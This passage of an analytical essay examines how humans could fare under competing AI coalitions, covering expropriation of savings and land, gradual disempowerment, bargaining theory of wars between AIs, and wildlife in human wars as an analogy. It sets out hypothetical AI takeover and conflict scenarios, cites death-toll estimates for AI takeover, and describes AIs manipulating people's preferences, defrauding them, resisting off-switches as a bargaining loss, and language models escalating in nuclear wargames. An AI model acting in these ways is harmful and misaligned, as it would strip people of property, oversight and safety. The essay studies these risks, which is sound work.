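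In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan raised a related worry about Hanson's ems. He argued that humans would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing, while ems would vastly outnumber them. Ems would also live so fast that a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a large risk in each human generation. In the MIT interview, Hanson says that ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so thirty years of em life would pass in 11 days. If each em generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking humans, the chance of an attack within thirty human years would be about 63 per cent.

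Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two, and the same calculation gives a risk of about 6 per cent over two years. But a stable order of AIs lasts a long time by definition, so Caplan's worry applies more strongly to it than to Hanson's short era.

Even among humans, savers are less secure than they may think. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, proposed that the state take over the country's private pension funds. The ten funds held about $30 billion for 9.5 million people, a quarter of the population, according to PBS's *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008). MercoPress's *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008) puts the total at $24 billion. On either figure, the average account held around $3,000. The Senate approved the plan by 46 votes to 18, thirty days after Fernández announced it,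 according to MercoPress.

The government did have a case. The funds' investments had fallen by 40 per cent on average that year, and an official said the state was already spending $1.3 billion a year to top up private pensions (Valente, 2008, *ARGENTINA*). Savers would now draw state pensions instead of private ones. Analysts told MercoPress that the change could protect savers from the market's fall but might lower their income in the long run.

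The state had taken from these savings before. Project Syndicate's *Preying on Pensions* describes how the government, desperate for money in late 2001, made the funds wait longer for repayment of the debt it owed them. It also converted that debt from dollars into pesos overnight. Government debt had made up more than 60 per cent of the funds' holdings.

Argentina's savers were promised a pension in return for their assets, so they weren't totally expropriated. But they lost control of those assets within weeks, even though they could vote and made up a quarter of the population. Their votes gave later governments a reason to keep paying them. If an AI coalition swapped human shares for a promise of support, humans would have no vote to enforce it.

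### How to lose an olive grove lawfully

The Argentine takeover was an act of parliament. AIs that controlled a legislature could likewise take human property legally, and that control might not be hard to get. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* notes that many people believe everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. All three would be hard to uphold once minds could pay to copy themselves. If running a copy on polling day cost $10, $80 billion would buy as many votes as there are people.

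An AI majority could then tax land. Suppose the teacher's grove brings in $2,000 a year from olives, but a coalition would pay $20,000 a year to put machines there. A tax of half the rental value would cost her $10,000 a year, five times what the olives earn, so she would have to rent the grove out or sell it. She would have more money than before, but she would have to buy her food at whatever price AIs had driven it to. As the tax approached the full $20,000, the price she could get for the grove would fall towards zero.

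Economists have long liked land taxes, because owners can't move land abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. AIs might adopt a land tax for the same reasons. They would also pay it on their own land, so the tax wouldn't suggest to any AI that it would be targeted next.

Bad bargains could do as much damage as taxes. Economists often assume that a government can make a market economy fair by giving poorer people money and letting them trade. The second welfare theorem shows that, under certain conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome once the government has redistributed wealth in the right way. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem may fail when AIs can outpace the institutions that check their conduct and can change what their customers want. An AI might persuade the teacher over several months that she wants to live in a virtual world, then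 trade her a place in it for the grove, with her agreement at every step. Perrier adds that money may not be able to replace some rights, so compensation wouldn't always help.

Fraud would be harder to spot if the cheat were far cleverer than its victim. A person who lost 1 per cent of her wealth a year to frauds too small to notice would lose almost two-thirds of it in a century.

Inflation can make people poorer even if nobody cheats them. If land and energy prices rise by 30 per cent a year, a pension fixed in money will buy only half as much of either in less than three years. Shares and land offer some protection, but many people's claims to future income are promises of money.

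### States that no longer need their citizens

Today, people rely on governments to protect them from most of these losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments do this partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Industrial economies needed educated workers, so rulers had a reason to build schools, and states that relied on mass armies had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

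AI could remove all these reasons at about the same time, without a coup or a conspiracy. Firms and governments would each replace people with AIs because the AIs were cheaper or better. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AIs to write and carry out the laws, and AI police could prevent a revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, which is much like Bales's disenfranchisement, people lose influence but stay comfortable. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy or firms stop making what humans need. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would delay absolute disempowerment, but it would also make people rely on a state that doesn't need them.

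The closest real example of a state that doesn't need its people is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other resources and so depends less on their taxes. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with generous public services. They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their rulers share the oil money but allow little political opposition. Those rulers still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison can't show how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

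Pensioners are a problem for the argument because they do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies treat them well. Their votes seem to be enough to secure this. Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive full automation. They suggest that even if nobody needed people's work, people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses.

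A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under their essay that such weapons mostly endanger humans, and that a state run on machines would have less and less to fear from them. If the threat worked, it would give that state a reason to keep fewer people, under closer guard. The reply seems right about a world of powerful AIs. Five coalitions with their own police, courts and power stations would need no human taxpayers or soldiers, and human votes would count only if the coalitions chose to obey them.

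### Sharing out what humans own

Most people also have little of this "human wealth". Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or have debts larger than their assets, and 42 per cent hold no shares. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots.

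If wealth among people living alongside AIs were distributed as unequally as stocks are among Americans, a typical person in the poorer half would own a fiftieth of the average. Suppose the average person began with 100 times what it takes to live. On the earlier assumptions, that would last 151 years. A typical person in the poorer half would begin with twice what it takes to live and run out after 23 years.

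Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They think full automation could push the figure for incomes to about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and knowledge that make their workers more productive.

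The losses could begin well before full automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises total output and consumption, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less than they would without it. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but prevent that growth.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposed remedies, from robot permits to taxes on computing power. They expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of computers and robots, so they favour policies that share out this income. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines. Another is a universal basic income that draws on capital taxes and rises with capital income. *Superintelligence 17* quotes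 an early version of universal basic capital, in which the government buys every citizen a mixed portfolio of shares at 18 and stops them from selling it immediately.

Trammell and Patel prefer a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a grant for every baby. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates their forecast that labour's share of income will vanish from their claim that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. The distinction matters because Trammell and Patel themselves note that taxing consumption could also even out how much people can spend.

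They worry more that capital would leave countries that tax it more. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is more hopeful that voters would tax idle, immortal billionaires until their fortunes grew more slowly than the economy, as long as democratic rules still applied.

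All these policies require a government that can tax whoever owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether income goes to foreigners or to AIs that own themselves. If AIs owned 95 per cent of the world's capital and humans couldn't tax them, people could share out only the other 5 per cent. In the example above, equal shares would still give everyone enough for 151 years, instead of leaving the poorer half to run out after 23.

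A tax on land could protect people for longer if they received the proceeds. Suppose AIs and humans paid the full rental value of all land into a fund that divided it equally among humans. Each person's income from the fund would rise as fast as rents, so it would always be enough to rent an equal share of the world's land, however rich the AIs became. The teacher might still lose her olive grove to the tax, but the fund would pay for her food. This would work only if the AIs kept paying the tax and took no share of the fund themselves. If they took shares, they could copy themselves and soon reduce each human's share to almost nothing.

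## If powerful AIs fought each other, how would humans be harmed?

Title deeds, shares and pensions have value only while the coalitions that honour them are at peace, and even a stable order can have wars. But war destroys things that AIs want, so it is puzzling that such capable agents would ever fight rather than make a deal.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting. If they can divide whatever is in dispute, and neither likes risk for its own sake, some peaceful division must leave both better off than war.

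Suppose two AI coalitions dispute a chain of solar farms worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30, from fighting, and should prefer any deal that gives it more than that. Both get more than 30 if the first coalition's share is between 30 and 70. The width of this bargaining range, 40, equals the two sides' combined cost of war.

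Bad information can eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. If both coalitions feel certain of victory, each expects 80 from fighting, and no division of 100 will satisfy them both. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

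A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, even when both sides agree about the odds. As in Salib and Goldstein's game, nobody can enforce a promise not to attack. Suppose a coalition that attacks by surprise wins 75 per cent of the time. Each coalition then expects 55 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55.

Shifts in power create a similar problem. Suppose the solar farms yield 100 a year for ten years, the winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 20 by fighting. A coalition with an even chance of winning today expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 20, or 480, from fighting now. By next year, its rival will be strong enough to win 95 per cent of the time. The rival could then expect 0.95 × 900 − 20, or 835, from a war, so it would leave the coalition at most 65 of the remaining 900. Even if the rival handed over the whole 100 this year, the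 coalition would get at most 165 by waiting, so it attacks now.

### When both sides are AIs

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that both kinds of failure would be unusually likely. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Training produces AIs whose plans even their makers can't read, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from.

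AIs could also gain power quickly by getting more chips and data, suddenly developing new abilities, or improving themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves more room for bargaining. Some compromises would shift power too. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI's position in the next negotiation, while winning permission to improve itself would strengthen it.

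A commenter on a forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AIs are a single party. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or one group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. The five coalitions would easily meet that condition. However, Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than people, because bargaining theory explains little about a conflict as one-sided as a person stepping on an anthill. The theory therefore fits a war between two of the coalitions, which are near equals, much better than a war between a coalition and humanity.

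Rapid shifts in power would be as dangerous between AIs as between AIs and people. A coalition that found a much better way to train its successors might overtake the others within months, so the others would have reason to attack before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly warns that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely.

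AIs might handle the information problem better than states do. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two highly capable AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the negotiators needed to know. In 1904, such a messenger could have studied Japan's war plan and told the Russians the odds without revealing the plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this idea mathematically in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, with agents that can read one another and reveal secrets only on agreed conditions. A jointly built enforcer, like Assadi's treaty bot, could help with the commitment problem.

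Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might fight anyway. They may be able to start a ruinous war well before they can inspect one another or build such an enforcer. Making themselves easier to inspect may take time that a rival could use to get ahead. Firm promises can also lead to war. If each coalition commits to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 before it learns that the other has done the same, they will fight even though both can be trusted completely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many results on how AIs could establish trust are still theoretical.

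If Clifton is right about the order in which these abilities arrive, the early decades of a multipolar order would be the most dangerous. But even AIs that rarely fought would have little reason to avoid the wars that were worst for people, because the bargaining range depends only on what the fighters themselves would lose, and they might not count human deaths as a loss.

Suppose the war over the solar farms would also cost people 60. If the coalitions bore that loss equally, their combined cost would be 100, and neither would expect to gain by fighting instead of splitting the farms equally, even if both felt sure of winning. Because they don't bear it, the bargaining range is only 40 wide. If new technology cut each coalition's own cost from 20 to 2, the range would shrink to 4, and a small disagreement about the odds could start a war.

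### How people would get hurt

The most familiar danger is that people would lose systems they share with AIs. Goldstein points out that data centres may stand inside cities, so attacking them could kill many residents. A coalition could also try to stop a rival's computers by cutting off their electricity, but the same grid may power water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals. The schoolteacher in Porto, who has a well and some solar panels, could manage for a while, but people in a tower block would run out of water much sooner.

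Attacks on power grids in human wars have often killed civilians, so we know this can happen. It is less clear whether AIs would still share a grid with people. Coalitions of AIs with their own power stations would have less reason to attack the human grid, but also less reason to repair it.

Damage to the air, climate or soil could last much longer than the fighting. Smoke from enough burning cities could block sunlight, and fallout or industrial poisons could ruin farmland. If a war halved the world's harvests for three years and people started with four months of stored food, they would have about 61 per cent of what they needed for that period. They could make up some of the shortfall by eating crops grown for animals, but only if someone could still deliver food to the hungry.

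People might also be harmed because they were valuable to one side, even though being useful protected people in the conquests of India and Mexico. If a coalition's servers depended on human technicians, a rival could attack the technicians to weaken it. If a coalition cared about people for their own sake, its rivals could threaten those people to win concessions. The attacker would intend these harms, so they would not strictly be collateral damage, though the quarrel would still be between AIs.

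Clifton describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against people. A blackmailer could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would die if the bargaining failed. For this to work, the blackmailer would have to believe that the AI really objected to the simulation.

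An arms race could hurt people without any fighting. In a common economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on arms. When *n* equal rivals compete for a prize, their total spending comes to

(*n* − 1) / *n*

of what the prize is worth. Two rivals spend half its value, and five spend 80 per cent, although each has the same chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything. The coalitions would need land and energy for all those factories and weapons, and people could lose theirs.

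Competition also makes it riskier for AIs to spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. An AI with no rivals could accept that delay even if it cared about people only slightly. In a race, a coalition that fell a month behind might never catch up. All five coalitions might prefer to spare people and still not do so, because none could trust the others to slow down too.

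### What could limit the harm

AIs would often have selfish reasons to fight carefully. An AI would gain more from capturing a power station than from destroying it, and with precise weapons it could disable a single building without burning the district around it. Much of the conflict might take place in computer networks, where Goldstein expects AIs to fight over information more than territory. That would still harm people if the networks also controlled their water and electricity.

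Fighting in space would be even safer for people, provided nothing fell to Earth and hit them. If AIs moved most of their chips and solar panels into orbit, their rivals would attack them there. But coalitions with little property left on Earth would also have less to lose if a war spread to the ground.

Deterrence protects people only from wars in which AIs would lose more than they could gain. People themselves could do little to deter AIs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If failed talks would leave people with half of what they had before AI, a deal would only have to leave them with slightly more than that. People's threats would also become less effective as AIs produced more. Losing 10 is serious for an AI that produces 100, but not for one that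 produces 100,000.

AIs might also agree in advance to fight in ways that do less damage to themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies agreements that reduce the damage from failed bargaining without leaving any party worse off. According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one version leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely, under assumptions that the researchers still want to relax or understand better. If two coalitions agreed to accept the result of a simulated war, people would be safe even if nobody had thought about them. But a war that does less damage to AIs could be worse for people, for example if the coalitions agreed to spare each other's data centres and fight over farmland.

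Rules of war would have to cover humans explicitly to prevent that. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and its rival gets 0.3. Restraint therefore makes sense only for a side that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be restrained too.

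Such expectations need a focal point. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that armies tend to stop at conspicuous boundaries, such as a coast or the line between using gas and not using it. The boundary usually has to matter to both sides. Each army spares the other's civilians partly because it has civilians of its own. Two AI coalitions would both have factories and backups to protect, so they could easily agree to spare those. They could agree to spare people just as easily if each coalition had people it valued, but a coalition that valued none would lose nothing by breaking the rule.

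Even AIs that didn't care about people might accept the edge of the atmosphere as a limit and fight only above it. It is as easy to recognize as a coast, and the rule would protect anything on Earth that all the coalitions wanted to keep. Goldstein also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for military actions. A list might match a human city with a particular cluster of computers, which the city's defenders would destroy if the city were destroyed. People could not carry out that threat against the five coalitions, but a coalition that cared about people could.

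AIs might not observe the limits on war that people do. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three leading language models play the heads of rival states in nuclear crises. The models escalated despite the taboo on nuclear weapons, although they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. They met threats with counter-threats more often than with compliance, and none ever gave way or withdrew. This is weak evidence about AIs with property of their own to lose, because the models were playing human leaders in a game.

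### Wars that machines can afford

People and machines need different things to survive, so the same war could be a setback for one and fatal to the other.

| Damage | Effect on people | Effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| A month without electricity | Many die for lack of clean water, medical care and food deliveries | They stop, and can restart when the power returns |
| Poisoned air | Death, perhaps within minutes | Little, if the equipment is sealed |
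| Two years of failed harvests | Famine | None directly |
| Loss of every chip factory | Hardship, but people lived without chips until the twentieth century | No replacements for worn-out parts |

AIs can also keep backups in several places, so a coalition could lose half its computers without losing any of its members. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons might do nothing to an AI. If so, AIs would have no reason to use them on one another, but they could use them on a rival's human workers without fearing retaliation in kind. A war that destroyed 2 per cent of each coalition's property and made the air unbreathable would be a small loss for the AIs.

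The last row of the table is some comfort. Chip factories depend on long supply chains, very pure water and extremely clean air, so a war that ruined the planet's surface could ruin them as well. As long as AIs need these factories on Earth, they would have a strong reason to avoid such a war. That reason would be much weaker once they could make chips underground or in space.

Even a terrible war might not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and some could adapt and recover. The harm would have to reach all of them and last longer than their supplies. Hunger, thirst and disease have killed people in many wars, but no war has come close to killing everyone. The claim that a war between AIs could do so rests on argument rather than observation.

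Published estimates of the death toll mostly concern AIs seizing power from people. Redwood Research guesses that such a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Levin expects either fairly few deaths or extinction (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). Neither guess applies directly to a war between coalitions that already hold power. But Redwood Research adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from killing people on a large scale, and this concern also applies to a world with many powerful AIs.

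### How a small yearly risk adds up

Nobody knows how likely a war fatal to humans would be in any one year. But even a small yearly chance adds up over time, just as the risk of deterrence breaking down does.

| Chance in any year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% |

If the yearly risk of a war that killed all humans were 0.1 per cent, most people would live and die without seeing one. But humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years, and a stable order could last much longer than that.

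The yearly risk that a war between AIs kills all humans depends on how many crises there are, how often a crisis becomes a war, and how often a war kills all humans. If there were two crises a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, and each war had a 5 per cent chance of killing all humans, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent. AIs that thought faster could greatly change the number of crises and the chance that each leads to war.

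Suppose AIs think a thousand times faster than people, as Hanson's ems typically do. If they also had crises a thousand times as often, there would be 2,000 a year. With the same odds in each crisis, the chance of a war fatal to humans would be about 63 per cent in the first year. The AIs would have to make each crisis about a thousand times safer to bring that chance back to 0.1 per cent.

Crises probably wouldn't multiply in proportion to how fast AIs think. AIs could invent threats and break alliances as fast as they could think, but many disputes would be about mines, launch sites and power stations, which take time to build however fast their owners think. Faster thinking would also help in some crises. If a missile took half an hour to arrive, an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a human would have the equivalent of three weeks to find out whether the warning was false. *Multi-Agent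 Risks from Advanced AI* also suggests that reliable AIs could avoid some human errors of judgement, because they can weigh more information and better estimate their own uncertainty.

An attack through a computer network leaves far less time. If it takes a tenth of a second, the AI has the equivalent of 100 seconds to respond, and Goldstein notes that hurried decisions contain more errors. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when computerised trading drove American share prices down by about 10 per cent before people could stop it. Share prices soon recovered, but the deaths in a "flash war" would be permanent. The article reports that a US government commission proposed automatic tripwires to halt such an escalation. AI coalitions might well adopt them, since an accidental war would waste their property too.

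The yearly risk could fall if AIs learned to inspect one another and keep treaties. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value every year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent, however long the order lasted. But if the yearly risk stopped falling at 0.1 per cent, those who survived the early years would face roughly a 10 per cent risk in every century that followed.

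## What does human warfare do to animals, and does the comparison hold?

Nobody has seen AIs fight a war, but wild animals have lived through many wars between creatures far more capable than they are. An antelope is neither an enemy nor an ally to the soldiers around it. The schoolteacher would be in much the same position if two of the five coalitions fought over Portugal. If wildlife usually survives human wars, that is some reason to hope people could survive wars between AIs.

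### Antelopes in African wars

*Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) concludes that war usually increases both hunting and habitat destruction, with some striking exceptions. In principle, war could also help animals. The paper considers the idea that war makes hungry people hunt more but clear less land, because the economy slows and many people leave.

Their best evidence is their own 2018 study. They searched nearly 500 sources for counts of large plant-eating mammals in Africa's protected areas between 1946 and 2010, according to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018). The counts gave them trends for 253 populations of 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 areas across 19 countries. They then compared each trend with how often people had fought in the area.

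Animal populations held steady in peacetime, but one year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to start a decline. Where fighting was most frequent, almost every population shrank. The frequency of conflict predicted these trends better than anything else the study tested, including drought, mining and corruption. The number of battle deaths made no detectable difference. Few populations disappeared, however, and Daskin told Vice that local extinctions were far rarer than expected.

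The study can't prove that fighting caused the declines. Hugh Possingham, then chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy, suggested that even minor conflicts may be a sign of wider failures in government and society, and that these failures do most of the damage. Researchers also count animals least often in the countries where wars are most common. In one widely used database, five countries supply 81 per cent of the data on Africa's large herbivores, carnivores and primates, so some extinctions elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

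### Hunger and missing guards

In *War and wildlife*, Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues (2016) reviewed 144 case studies from around the world and found 24 ways in which war affects wildlife.

| Effect of war | Case studies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Governments and parks enforce conservation laws less | 67 |
| Displaced people gather wood and other resources | 42 |
| People avoid the war zone, which helps wildlife | 35 |
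| Displaced people hunt for food | 34 |
| Mines, bombs and chemicals kill animals | 30 |
| Fighters hunt for food | 27 |
| Armies damage the environment as a tactic | 23 |
| Fighters sell ivory and other animal products to pay for the war | 19 |

Weapons kill animals, but researchers more often blame hunger, hunting and the loss of protection. Of the case studies, 94 per cent mention something that harmed wildlife and 33 per cent mention something that helped it, so at least 27 per cent mention both. These figures count studies that mention an effect, not animals killed, and few of the studies tested cause and effect.

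Even in well-known cases, it can be unclear how war harmed animals. Daskin and Pringle write that the last wild northern white rhinos disappeared from Garamba National Park, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, after anti-poaching efforts broke down in the wars of the 1990s. Gaynor and colleagues cite an assessment of the same park which found that hunting increased even though patrols continued throughout the conflict. If that is right, patrols were not enough to protect the park's animals.

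AIs wouldn't hunt people for food, but a coalition that had lost its power stations might take electricity or land from people to keep fighting. It might also send the AI police who protected the teacher's grove to the front, and then anyone could take the grove. Either could happen in a small war. In Africa, animals declined even where battles killed few people, so the number of machines lost in an AI war might be a poor guide to how much people suffered.

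Pets may be a better comparison than antelopes for people who depend on AIs for medicine. In *Beyond the battlefield*, a survey of Ukrainian vets, about 60 per cent said animal welfare was worse than before Russia's full-scale invasion. They described delayed care, interrupted treatment for long-term illnesses and owners who couldn't pay, as well as injuries from the fighting.

The African evidence comes largely from civil wars, so it may understate the danger from weapons in a war between AI coalitions, which would be more like states than militias. Half of Gaynor and colleagues' Middle Eastern case studies involve wars between states, which tended to be shorter but were fought with more destructive tactics. Weapons were the most common cause of harm in the Middle Eastern studies, mentioned in 11 of 17. In 1991, for instance, Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells, and the pollution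 killed seabirds and fish far down the Persian Gulf.

### Animals that armies can use

Being useful protected some conquered people, such as the Indian princes, but in war it often makes things worse for animals. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* reports that militias in Congo's war of 1995 to 2006 competed for anything they could easily sell, and that elephants were their most important animal targets because of their ivory and meat. Daskin and Pringle report that charcoal producers controlled by local militias killed mountain gorillas to undermine the national park that protected the forest.

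Unlike the princes, who were useful alive, an elephant is worth most to a militia dead. Horses in the First World War were also useful alive, but a commonly repeated estimate is that eight million died. Exhaustion, disease and exposure killed many more of them than gunfire did. Armies ran veterinary hospitals because they needed the horses, but they also worked them to death, because moving a gun today could matter more than having a healthy horse next year.

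Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs applies here. A coalition that normally took good care of its human technicians might stop doing so if it expected to lose a war within days.

Animals that hunters couldn't reach often did better. During Zimbabwe's war in the 1970s, elephants multiplied, reportedly because the bush was too dangerous even for poachers. *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, a study of Angola's civil war, notes that minefields can become refuges for game because hunters and settlers stay away. Similarly, a remote village with nothing the coalitions wanted might be safer than a town full of useful engineers, as long as the war didn't ruin the village's air, water or soil.

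### When conflict keeps people away

The best-known refuge is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, where few people have set foot for over 70 years. Google Arts & Culture's *Animals Living in the DMZ* reports 6,168 species in the area, and Asia Business Daily's *The DMZ Dividing North and South is a Wildlife Paradise* says that 38 per cent of South Korea's 267 endangered species live there. Eum (2025) gives a lower count of about 4,315 species for South Korea's restricted border area, but that is still 16.5 per cent of the country's known species on 1.13 per cent of its land.

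Deterrence, rather than war, protects these animals. Neither army can build on the land without alarming the other, and Michigan Public's *In Korean DMZ, Wildlife Thrives* (2019) reports that some conservationists worry about what peace would do to the land. AI coalitions might leave similar strips of empty land between them. If these strips covered 1.13 per cent of the world's land and people lived there at today's average density, they would hold about 90 million of the world's eight billion people. The coalitions would have to let people in, which the Korean armies don't.

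Fish in the North Sea benefited from both world wars. The Second World War stopped commercial fishing across a large area for six years. In *An unintended experiment in fisheries science*, Reid uses scientific catches from 1928 to 1958 to show how three species of the cod family responded, and concludes that wild stocks can recover quickly when fishing stops. Pope and Macer (1996) found that stocks grew after both wars for the same reason.

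Something similar is happening in parts of Ukraine. In EcoPolitic's *It's not just war and poachers*, a Ukrainian zoologist says that large animals fled the front within about a year, but that a wartime ban on hunting has increased their numbers elsewhere. Semenova's *Roe deer, deer, wild boars* reports foresters' counts from two western regions, where wild boar increased by 32 per cent in three years, roe deer by 30 per cent and other deer by 16 per cent. The foresters also fed the animals and bred some of them, so the increases can't be attributed to the ban alone.

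In all these places, conflict helped animals by interrupting something that harmed them in peacetime. A war between AIs would help people this way only if peaceful AIs were already harming them more than the war would, for example by covering their farmland with solar panels. A war that stopped the construction might then give people a few more harvests.

Peace can be dangerous for whatever lives on land that others want, as it was in Colombia. During the country's long civil war, armed groups made people leave up to 30 per cent of some forests standing, partly so that the groups could hide there. After the peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600 per cent between 2017 and 2018. Still, Daskin and Pringle judge that the war was bad for Colombia's forests overall. Across the tropics, forests shrank two to four times as fast in places with conflict as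 in peaceful ones between 1992 and 2015, although that comparison did not adjust for differences in population density or access.

War has wiped out some animals, including the last wild northern white rhinos, but peacetime hunting and land use have probably driven far more species extinct. The dodo, for example, died out without a war. Any one place is at war only some of the time, whereas farms, roads and towns keep spreading.

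### Deer can't negotiate

Recent studies from Ukraine show that animals can do little to avoid a war. In *Active European warzone impacts raptor migration* (2024), Russell, Franco and colleagues followed 19 tagged eagles that crossed the country in March and April 2022. The birds flew an average of 85 kilometres further than in earlier years, and the share that stopped to rest in Ukraine fell from 90 to 32 per cent. They detoured around some of the fighting but still flew through the war zone to reach their breeding grounds.

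Researchers already had camera traps around the Chornobyl nuclear plant to study lynx when Russian forces occupied the area for 36 days that spring. The University of Freiburg's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026) reports that they later recovered pictures from 31 of the cameras. Red deer and foxes were less active at night than a year earlier. As fighting intensified, the cameras recorded fewer roe deer and more red deer. Neither study measured how many animals died, but both show animals reacting to a danger they could not foresee.

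Unlike animals, people could read a warning, agree on a safe route with both coalitions and leave before the first attack. This would help only if they had somewhere to go, food when they got there, and coalitions that kept the agreement. Rebels once publicly promised to protect Congo's northern white rhinos, perhaps to win sympathy abroad. Only two of the rhinos are left, both females in captivity in Kenya.

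Owning property could help people in peacetime and endanger them in war. If the teacher rents part of her grove to a coalition for a cable station, she earns an income, which no antelope can do, but she also lives beside something a rival coalition would want to destroy. Unlike deer, people can also take sides in a war, so an AI might have good reason to suspect her of spying.

### Soldiers need to breathe

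The comparison is too hopeful in one important way. Human armies need air, water and crops, so they have strong reasons not to destroy them, and animals benefit from that restraint. AIs might need none of these things. If so, they could win a war on a dead planet, and we can infer almost nothing about such a war from the record of human ones.

Even human armies sometimes attack an environment. American forces sprayed herbicides over Vietnam's forests in the 1960s and 1970s. *The environmental health impacts of Russia’s war on Ukraine* estimates that military activity has harmed about 30 per cent of Ukraine's protected areas. After Russian troops blew up the Kakhovka hydroelectric station in 2023, the flood damaged forests of a rare birch that grows mainly in southern Ukraine, according to *Mapping the endemic Betula borysthenica Klokov in southern Ukraine*. The birch was harmed incidentally,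 because much of its range lay downstream.

A local disaster like this flood could not kill everyone, but a war that damaged the whole world at once might. Suppose an ordinary war between AIs has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all humans, and one that poisons the air has a 90 per cent chance. If only one war in fifty poisons the air, the average risk per war is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9,

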